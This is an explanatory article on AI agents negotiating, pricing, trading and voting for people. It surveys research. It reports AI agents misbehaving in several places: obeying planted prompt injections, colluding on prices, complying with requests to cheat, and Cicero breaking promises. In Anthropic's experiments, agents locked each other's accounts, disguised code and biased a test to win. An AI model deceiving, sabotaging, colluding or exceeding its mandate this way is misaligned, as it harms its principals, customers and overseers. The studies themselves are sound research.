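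An agent may be favouring the first offer if it pays soon after receiving it, with other enquiries still unanswered. If three equally good offers arrive in random order, the first should win about a third of the time. A program could guard against the problem by waiting for several offers, dropping those that miss a requirement and choosing the cheapest. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, but when they gave agents the three best-matching businesses at the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Much of the loss therefore came before the bargaining began.

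### Believing the other side

The same study tested whether businesses could win customers by lying to the customers' agents. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake credentials, false claims of popularity or frightening claims about competitors. Others contained text written to look like an instruction to the customer's agent, an attack called prompt injection. Prompt injection works because a language model reads its principal's instructions and the seller's messages as one stream of text and may not distinguish between them.

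Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the businesses' attempts at manipulation, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that used prompt injection. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented popularity. When such a lie sends a customer to a business that can't meet their needs, it reduces the total surplus as well as shifting it, and honest businesses lose sales.

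An agent may have been tricked if its stated reason for a choice appears only in the seller's messages. Before the agent pays, a program can check claims such as a licence number against an outside record. Limits on what the agent may do help when detection fails, because a tricked agent that can spend only £50 with approved sellers can lose little. Bansal and colleagues compared how well models resisted manipulation but did not test any added protection.

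An agent may also mislead the other side without being told to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to a gap between what the principal has promised and how the agent interprets the promise while it works. For example, a firm may promise to deal fairly while its agent exaggerates how urgently it needs a shared resource. This is hardest to catch when the agent is honest in many small deals and then cheats in a large one, so a good record on small deals is weak evidence about the large one. The natural safeguard is to give the agent a list of facts it may state and have a program flag any claim that isn't on the list.

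### Asking a machine to be dishonest

Sometimes the dishonesty comes from the principal. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using a game in which people privately watch ten rolls of a die and report the results. Each roll pays as many cents as the number reported, so anyone can earn more by lying. The researchers assigned 597 people either to report for themselves or to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways.

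| How people reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| For themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues favour the explanation that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and avoid writing a plain lie such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".

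The evidence does not show that people generally cheat more through machines. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as most users of today's agents do, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked human agents for it about as often as machines. In a second game, participants reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Those instructing a machine wanted to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a person.

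The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed requests to cheat. When asked to cheat fully, human agents did so about 25% to 40% of the time, although they earned money for complying. The four language models complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings reduce cheating. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced it less than a direct ban on misreporting the die roll, and the ban worked best at the end of the user's message. Even there, it usually didn't eliminate cheating. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded to the warnings most readily. A platform could add such a ban automatically, but the ban would have to name the specific lie, and there are many more ways to lie in a negotiation than in reporting a die roll.

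Neither game involved bargaining, and the die game paid only cents, so the rates may not carry over to a house sale. The mechanism probably does, because "get me the best price you can" resembles the profit end of the dial. In the simulated house sale, GPT-o4-mini invented outside offers without being told to. A successful bluff just shifts surplus from one party to the other. But if agents bluff so often that nobody believes a true claim, the parties lose the frank conversation that lets people agree on a single price and bargain more efficiently than theory predicts. Auditors should read the instructions as well as the transcript, and treat instructions that state only a goal as a warning sign.

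### High prices without an agreement

Agents that set prices can serve their own principals very well at the expense of customers, whereas in the failures above an agent served its principal badly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026), two competing firms each had their own GPT-4 agent. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price and then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They couldn't exchange messages and were instructed to maximise long-run profit.

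The researchers compared the agents' prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. When each product costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. The agents settled on prices above the competitive price without any agreement, and with one version of the instructions their joint profits came close to what a monopoly would earn.

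The experiment's demand formula shows how high prices can last. If both firms charge 1.93, each earns about 33.7 a round. If one firm cuts its price to 1.60, it earns 40.7 and its rival earns 17.1. But if the rival responds and both prices fall to the competitive level, each earns 22.3. The firm that cut its price gains 7 once, then earns 11.4 less in every round of low prices, so a firm that expects retaliation keeps its price high.

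To test whether the agents behaved this way, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price than it had the first time. Agents also lowered their prices after a rival's cut and kept them lower for several rounds. The revised study's introduction reports that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

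Small changes in the wording of agents' instructions affected the prices they set. Agents told not to take actions that undermine profitability set substantially higher prices than agents told that a lower price usually sells more, although the first group already knew that lower prices sell more. A regulator reading either version would probably see nothing wrong with it.

High prices transfer some of customers' surplus to firms and destroy some of it. By the same formula, going from the competitive price to the monopoly price reduces customers' surplus by 38.8 a round. The firms gain 22.9 of that, and the other 15.9 is lost because some customers who would have paid more than the cost of the product no longer buy it.

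Follow-up work suggests that the effect depends on how similar the sellers are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the openly available model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one factor at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
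| One patient agent and one older type of learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The calculation above explains the first few results. A short-sighted agent takes the gain of 7 today, and an agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't punish a price cut. The larger and smaller versions of the model kept prices high by becoming leader and follower, so a difference in capability didn't prevent high prices here. Three sellers reached higher prices than two, though more slowly, so adding one competitor doesn't reliably lower prices.

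*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level. Garra then tested three guards. A warning in the instructions reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. A simulated penalty that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active new seller worked best. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. All of these tests were small and used simulated markets, and a real regulator would have to estimate the competitive price before charging a penalty.

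A regulator looking for this behaviour could check whether sellers follow each other's price changes for several rounds, whether prices stay well above costs, and whether the agents' notes mention price wars. None of these is proof, since rivals' prices also move together when their costs rise. Most evidence from real markets concerns older software. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, in which pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

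### Agents whose provider has an interest in the deal

One supplier can also serve several competitors. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. Keppo and colleagues describe the case as being about information sharing between competitors. Their own experiment is consistent with that concern, since unequal data lowered prices. Prices can stay high in such a market even if every landlord deals honestly with every tenant.

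The company behind an agent may also earn money from the other side. The Business Times column *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes an agent from Meta that found a cheaper internet plan and offered to phone the provider to haggle. Meta has no obvious stake in that call, but it would if the provider paid it for every customer who stayed.

Suppose two hotels each charge £80 a night, and a traveller values a night at £110 in the first and £100 in the second. The second hotel pays the agent's provider £8 per booking. If the agent books it, the traveller gains £20 instead of £30. The provider's £8 comes out of the hotel's takings, so if the hotels' costs are the same, the combined gain to the traveller, hotels and provider falls by £10, the difference between what the two rooms are worth to the traveller. The agent can do this without lying. Since agents often accept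 the first proposal, a provider could steer them by controlling which offer arrives first.

Evidence on this failure is thinner than on the others. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of shopping agents, and customers lost. Theory also gives reason to worry, since a profit-seeking broker in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model realises only half of the possible gains from trade.

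Steering would be hard for a single user to detect because the chosen hotel is usually reasonable. An auditor could send the same request many times through agents from several providers and check whether each agent picks the businesses that pay its provider more often than the other agents do. Requiring providers to disclose commissions would make this test much easier. Charging users a fee instead of taking commissions removes the most direct incentive to steer, unless the provider also sells things itself.

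### Sending a tougher agent than yourself

A principal can cause bargaining to fail by deliberately choosing an agent that is tougher than they are. Economists call this choice strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who can't give way may do better than one who can, because the other side must then choose between a poor deal and none. A principal can put themselves in this position by sending a representative with rigid instructions.

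Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points, and each can send a soft agent or a hard one. Two soft agents split the points evenly. A hard agent gets 70 points against a soft one, which gets 30. Two hard agents never agree, so both sides get nothing.

| | B sends a soft agent | B sends a hard agent |
|---|---|---|
| A sends a soft agent | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A sends a hard agent | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to send a soft agent, A should send a hard one and get 70 instead of 50. If A expects a hard agent, A should send a soft one and get 30 instead of nothing. There are therefore two stable outcomes, each with one hard agent and one soft one. In both, the total is still 100, and the hard agent only moves 20 points from one side to the other.

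Neither side wants to be the soft one, though, and they may have no way of settling who will be. The remaining equilibrium is for each to choose at random. Let p be the chance that the other side sends a hard agent. A soft agent then earns 50(1 − p) + 30p = 50 − 20p on average, and a hard agent earns 70(1 − p). Each side is willing to mix only if the two are equal:

50 − 20p = 70 − 70p, so p = 0.4

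Each side sends a hard agent 40% of the time. Both do so in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, and those talks fail, which loses 16 of every 100 points on average. Each side expects 50 − 20 × 0.4 = 42 points, instead of the 50 it would get if both sent soft agents. The figures would be the same if 40% of the people in a large market always used hard agents and the rest never did.

Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that similar incentives affect how firms pay their managers. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner gains by rewarding the manager partly for sales, because rivals then expect high output and produce less. When both owners do this, both earn less than if neither had. When firms compete on price, owners prefer managers who care less about sales, and customers pay higher prices.

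Strategic delegation works only if the other side knows about the hard agent and believes that it won't change. An AI agent's instructions are usually private, and its principal can rewrite them in seconds, so a claim to have a rigid agent isn't very credible. That may limit the damage from strategic delegation. Principals still have a reason to try it, since Liang and Xu's sellers often earned more by exaggerating their patience. But the buyers in that test couldn't exaggerate in return, so it was like sending a hard agent to meet one that is always soft.

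A group can also benefit when its members can't change course. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people had to reach a shared goal or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when members chose a preset agent or programmed one, apparently because nobody could back out in reaction to what others did.

A group can tell that strategic delegation is costing it money when a growing share of its talks collapse even though both sides could have gained from a deal. A fallback, such as an arbitrator who imposes a deal when two hard agents get stuck, can guard against this, but in the game above a weak fallback makes things worse. If it gives each side 20 points, sending a hard agent becomes less risky, so each side does so two thirds of the time, and its expected result falls from 42 points to about 37. If the fallback gives each side 45 points,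 both always send hard agents and always end up with the arbitrator, but they still do better than without one. In this game, a fallback helps only if it gives each side more than 42 points.

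## Bargaining among many agents

Two bargainers either agree or walk away. With three, two can make a deal that leaves out the third, which sometimes benefits the pair but makes the group as a whole worse off.

### How two can shut out a third

Suppose Department C joins A and B, and the three are deciding whether to apply together for a grant. All three would win funding worth 120 points, any two would win 100, and one alone would win nothing. An even three-way split gives each department 40 points. But A and B can form a coalition, a subset of the parties that makes its own deal, and take 50 each. They gain 10 points each, C loses 40, and the total falls by 20.

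That pair isn't safe either. C can offer B 55 of the 100 points and keep 45, which leaves A with nothing, and A can then win C back by offering it 50. No division of the 120 points stops this switching, which resembles the cycles that can occur in majority voting. Every pair must get at least 100 points between them if no pair is to gain by leaving. Adding the requirements for the three pairs counts each department twice, so the departments would need 300 ÷ 2 = 150 points in total. If a joint grant were worth 160, an even split would give each pair about 107, and nobody would leave. The danger of exclusion is therefore greatest when the last party to join adds little.

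*From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) points out that three agents can form seven coalitions, counting single agents. In general, n agents can form 2^n − 1, so ten can form 1,023 and twenty more than a million. People can't consider that many, but agents that negotiate almost for free could try far more of them, which might make it easier to find a profitable coalition that leaves somebody out.

Agents can also make side deals. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of agents that share a coding project and compete for slots, describes coalitions in which an agent gave a slot to its ally even though a rival's request was just as good. Some agents gave two others inconsistent information through simultaneous private channels, which kept the two from coordinating. A platform could counter this by showing every binding offer to all the parties.

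### Proposals and vetoes

When two votes out of three are enough, whoever makes the proposals has great power. Suppose A, B and C each have 30 points, and only A may propose changes. A first proposes 59 points for itself, 31 for B and none for C, and B votes yes. Then A proposes 89 for itself, none for B and 1 for C, and C votes yes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions about equilibrium, thinking ahead doesn't protect voters from such a proposer. In problems of dividing a fixed sum, three rounds are enough for the proposer to get its favourite outcome under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

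Limited reasoning can lead proposers to share more. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) describes an example in which perfectly rational play lets the first proposer, Alice, keep the whole prize, because she needs only Carol's vote and Carol expects nothing if the first offer fails. If Alice isn't sure that she or the others have worked this out correctly, she may hedge with a generous offer, or even one that benefits everybody. Agents that calculate better than people might therefore leave someone out more often.

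Giving every party a veto prevents this kind of exclusion, but it can also prevent agreement. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three representatives in 12 games where the proposer's interests clashed with another party's. Each game had one plan that benefited everyone. Ali ran the games under majority and unanimous voting, with and without messages between the agents, which gave 24 final votes under each rule. Under majority voting, 15 offers passed, and each left one party worse off than no deal. Under unanimous voting, only two passed. Both benefited everyone, but nobody gained anything from the other 22 votes.

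In a second experiment, the model Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 new games under unanimity. The party at risk first asked for a plan, then the proposer made a single offer. These were the choices in one of the games, in points:

| Plan | Proposer | Party at risk | Third party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |
| Requested by the party at risk | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
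| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |

The party at risk vetoed the offer, so all three got the points for no deal. A record of the vote would show only that this party had blocked an agreement, not that it had earlier asked for a plan that would have left everyone better off. A mediator that maximised total points would have backed the vetoed plan, which has the largest total. The plan the party had asked for has the largest Nash product.

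The party at risk asked for a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games, but such a plan passed in only 6. When Ali also showed the proposer how many parties would gain from each plan, one passed in 31. Even so, a proposer choosing at random would have offered one about half the time, because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone. A rule that put the requested plan to a vote would have offered one every time, but Ali didn't test that rule. Each experiment also used the same model in all three roles.

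Some parties may not want an agreement at all. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), an early multi-party test for language models, only about 55 of 720 possible deals met the minimum terms of enough parties to pass. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) built on that test with five parties that negotiated repeatedly, one of which secretly tried to prevent any deal. A deal needed four votes, so the saboteur couldn't block it alone, but without the saboteur's vote the other four all had to agree.

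After each game, the agents scored how much they trusted one another. They identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone didn't significantly raise the number of agreements. Telling the agents how to use the scores when proposing and voting raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points. More agreements are good only if the parties gain from them. Without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement 99.5% of the time, but its rate of deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum was 67.8%. With reasoning switched on, that rate fell to 14.7%.

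### People, language models and Bayesian agents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by Google DeepMind researchers and academics, compared people with two kinds of agent in the same three-player game. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. In each of nine turns, one player offered to trade some chips for others, and the remaining two privately accepted or refused. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade.

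The researchers recruited 216 people, who kept their gains from one of their two games, and then replayed the same starting positions with language models and with Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that considers every set of values the other players might have, rules out those that don't fit their decisions so far, and makes the offer with the highest expected gain. Every group contained only one type of player. These are the shares of the largest possible surplus that they achieved:

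| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

Only GPT-4o performed similarly to people, and its small lead could easily be due to chance. Gemini did clearly worse.

GPT-4o also reached its result in a different way. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, even though they were anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect. Language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and other language models usually accepted. People refused one another's offers more often. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but their completed trades were worth more.

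Language models often missed better trades because they had traded their chips away early. In one game, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones on the first turn and gained $1.80. The next player offered ten blue chips for ten red, a trade worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left.

Generosity does little harm to a group of generous agents, since one member's concession is another's gain. A principal whose generous agent bargains with a Bayesian agent could lose a lot, but Qian and colleagues never put different types of agent in the same game, so they couldn't measure how much. The Bayesian agents also had an advantage because their program was written for this exact game. Both language models date from 2024.

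The language models traded for values that the researchers had assigned, so no one gained or lost from the trades. The same is true of the agents in the experiments by Ali and by Sarker and colleagues. These studies show how agents behave when several parties bargain, but evidence about human welfare requires studying agents that act for people.

In a chip-trading experiment with 243 people, players could let an agent, the Delegate, take their turn, and they kept what they earned. Zhu and colleagues compared their groups with earlier groups of unaided people, who had achieved 53.7% of the possible surplus. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more. This gain was significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the new or earlier groups, so the improvement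 is plausible but not firmly established.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether players who bargained without help were worse off, and found that they were better off. In games where the Delegate was available, trades that people proposed themselves created 13% to 16% more joint surplus than in games with the Advisor or the Coach. The researchers attribute this to the agents' better offers, which improved the market for everyone. People chose when to use the agent, so they may also have delegated the difficult turns and kept the easy ones.

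### Cicero and Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Promises aren't binding, and players need allies to make much progress, so they can gain from both cooperation and well-timed betrayal.

In 2022, Meta's Cicero combined planning with conversation. A planning program predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, then chose moves for Cicero that would do well against them while staying close to how people play. A language model wrote messages to fit Cicero's planned moves and the moves it was trying to get from the other player. Filters removed messages that made no sense or would have harmed Cicero's position. When replies came in, the planner updated its predictions and chose moves again.

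Meta entered Cicero in an anonymous online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. It scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to other players. Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and co-authors disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception, using transcripts of the games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It promised to support England if anyone invaded the North Sea, then told Germany that England trusted it and that the attack could begin. Cicero was trained to base its messages on the moves it was planning at the time, but nothing stopped it from changing its plans afterwards. An agent built this way can make a sincere promise and later break it, and the business partners of whoever it represents would probably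 still call that dishonest.

In a 2024 study of about two dozen games between Cicero and people, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero consistently outplayed people through strategy but had limited ability to persuade or deceive them. Its league result is therefore weaker evidence of skill at building agreements than it first appears.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including its negotiations, without special training. Larger models played best, and smaller ones played adequately. Results vary so much between matches that a single win is poor evidence of a model's skill. Neither Cicero nor these models represented a principal who would have to live with a broken alliance.

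### Shared resources

Agents can damage a group without bargaining, by each taking a little too much of something they share. GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tested this with five language-model agents and a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The lake starts full, and the fish left each month double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so they can keep fishing indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock recovers to only 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, which is less than the 60 they would take in the third.

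Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk helped, and so did having each agent consider what would happen if everyone took as much as it planned to take. The models were from 2024 and earlier.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report a broader test of cooperation, a contest in which 25 teams wrote instructions and supporting programs for agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They faced unfamiliar partners in situations such as haggling over fruit, deciding whether to join a strike and forming an alliance between two villages. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), the average score was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly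 better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent.

Agents did worse when a situation called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents stood out mainly for their persuasion. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so some agents had probably learned the exercises instead of a general skill. The contest is weak evidence about today's strongest models, and all of its agents pursued goals the organisers had set.

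Stronger models can still exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests resulted in 117 accepted jobs, about one in 20,000. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's willingness to collaborate. A program could limit each agent's requests without their agreement.

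### Claude agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also tested agents whose goals can't all be met. It put three copies of a model on a project and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about one another. It ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

All the models soon treated the others as saboteurs and sabotaged them in return. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's work. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although agents from the Mythos family often locked the others out first. In many runs that ended in a truce, the agents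 apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a person to intervene.

Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other two conceded and abandoned their instructions. This is better than sabotage, but if real people had given those instructions, two of them would have lost a contest that they hadn't approved and that another party's agent had biased. An agent's mandate should therefore specify whether it may concede the whole task.

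Agents running on the same model also tend to act alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their separate copies of a project. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, all the agents stopped cooperating at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards. The same tendency may help explain why Anthropic's agents, like those in earlier pricing experiments, kept prices high without communicating. Anthropic expects agents in real markets to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

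Discussion among the agents could also make decisions worse. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, taken together, favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups using other models 17% to 36%, over 400 runs per model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups using the other models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because they relied on what everyone already knew.

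Groups can still achieve a lot when their members' work doesn't conflict. Forty-five Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The group used about four times as much computing and could search more of the code. In the parts that both searched, they were similarly efficient but found mostly different flaws.

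### Conventions that no party chose

A group of agents can also develop a convention that none of their principals asked for. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each pick one of ten letters. If the two picked the same letter, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

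Some letters won much more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference. The researchers traced this to how agents reacted to experience, using a version with only the letters Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8% of the time on its first choice, which is consistent with chance. After it had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, it picked M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it picked Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this made M more common in later meetings, until it won.

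The same process could matter in a market. If trading agents settled on making the buyer pay for delivery, every sale would shift money from buyers to sellers, yet each agent might appear neutral when tested alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can also strengthen or override a model's existing bias, and that the effect doesn't change steadily with group size. A test with ten agents may therefore poorly predict how a thousand would behave in a market.

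Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter, to see what share of the group it took to overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In an earlier experiment with people, it was about 25%. With some models, someone who controls a small share of the agents could change a convention that the rest follow.

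De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions in a similar way, with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing views. One agent at a time saw what everyone else in the group supported and then chose a side. A single formula fitted nearly all the results:

chance of choosing the first view = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

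Here tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and m is the first view's lead, from −1 if no agent holds it to 1 if all do. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h how much they favour the first view themselves. Suppose β is 1.5, h is 0.1 (a slight preference for the first view), and 5 of 50 agents hold that view, so m is −0.8. Each agent then has an 11% chance of choosing it, and the group stays at about 44 to 6 against it. If h is 0.3, the chance is 18%. Support for the first view then grows, which raises the next agent's chance of choosing it, until most agents hold it.

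For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck on the view it would otherwise reject, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. When the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, the group switched sides on a question about gender and did not switch back after the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group, though 35 is not a small number to add to a group of 50.

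No one told the agents in the letter and opinion experiments which side to take, so they weren't betraying a principal if they switched sides. Agents with clear instructions may be harder to sway, but neither team tested this. Having agents record their choices before they see anyone else's would remove the pressure to conform, but it would also stop them from changing their minds when another agent has a fact they lack.

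## Agents that vote in people's place

When agents vote instead of bargaining, an aggregation rule settles the result even if they disagree. An agent predicts how each absent person would vote, and the organisers add these predictions to the votes people cast themselves before applying the rule. Agents get many individual votes wrong, as simulations of individuals do, so the accuracy of the group's result depends on whether the mistakes cancel out.

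### When mistakes cancel

Suppose a town of 100,000 voters is deciding whether to build a tram line, and 52% want it. Each voter has an agent with a 70% chance of voting as that voter would. On average, the agents vote Yes for 36,400 of the 52,000 supporters and, by mistake, for 14,400 of the 48,000 opponents. That makes 50,800 Yes votes, so the tram still wins. The agents get 30,000 votes wrong, but the mistakes in each direction nearly balance.

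The lead shrinks from 4 points to 1.6, so random errors are more likely to change the result. The chance of a wrong result is negligible with 100,000 voters, about 4% with 10,000, and about 29% with 1,000.

Suppose the agents are right about 68% of supporters and 72% of opponents, perhaps because their training data contained more complaints about trams. Their overall accuracy is still almost 70%, but they cast only 48,800 Yes votes, and the tram loses. A larger electorate would only make the wrong result more certain. A random sample of 1,000 people voting for themselves would pick the right winner about 90% of the time, while 100,000 slightly biased agents would almost never do so.

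Real votes reduce the bias. If a representative half of the town votes in person, Yes wins again with 50.4%. Organisers therefore need to know how accurate the agents are for each side and what share of the votes they cast.

### Early tests in Brazil and Zurich

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election to predict people's choices between policies rather than their votes for candidates. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with details such as their age, education and political views, and then used the models to predict the choices of the other half.

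LLaMA-2, the best model, correctly predicted which of two policies a person would choose 77% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a rule that assumes left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. When both policies came from the same candidate, where that rule can't make a prediction, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

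The models were most useful when few people had answered. The choices of 5% of the participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. When a quarter of the participants had answered, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

All six models predicted the choices of left-wing participants and graduates more accurately than those of others, a bias that could have defeated the tram proposal. Some also changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the two policies. The volunteers weren't a representative sample of Brazilians. Gudiño and colleagues said that such models weren't ready for real use.

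Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), extends this work to Swiss political parties. He builds an agent for each lawmaker from their legislative record, then has the agents from one party discuss an issue and produce joint statements. These agents are harder to check than an agent for one person, because a party's members disagree and no single member can confirm that the agents represented the party accurately.

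*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared whole ballots. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 played 180 voters, matching 180 people who had taken part in an online experiment. The task was to choose among 24 projects for Zurich, each costing 5,000 or 10,000 francs, with a budget of 60,000 francs. The order of the list affected the models' votes, and Yang and colleagues warned that AI voters could make a group's choices less diverse.

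### Standing in for absent voters

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, ran a much larger test, with over 50,000 AI voters in 363 real elections. In US national elections, the AI choices matched people's 84.5% of the time on average. The match was far lower in Aarau, a Swiss city where residents voted on which local projects to fund. Measured by comparing pairs of projects, it averaged 28% for a trial ballot in a survey and under 6% for the real ballot.

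The group results matched better than the individual ballots, but how much better depended on the rule for combining votes. The usual rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among voters and spends each person's share only on projects they voted for.

Suppose ten residents have 100,000 francs to spend. Six want a playground for 60,000 and a car park for 40,000, and the other four want a garden for 40,000. The usual rule funds the playground and the car park, so the other four get nothing. Under equal shares, each resident has 10,000 francs. The six spend all of theirs on the playground, and the four can pay for the garden.

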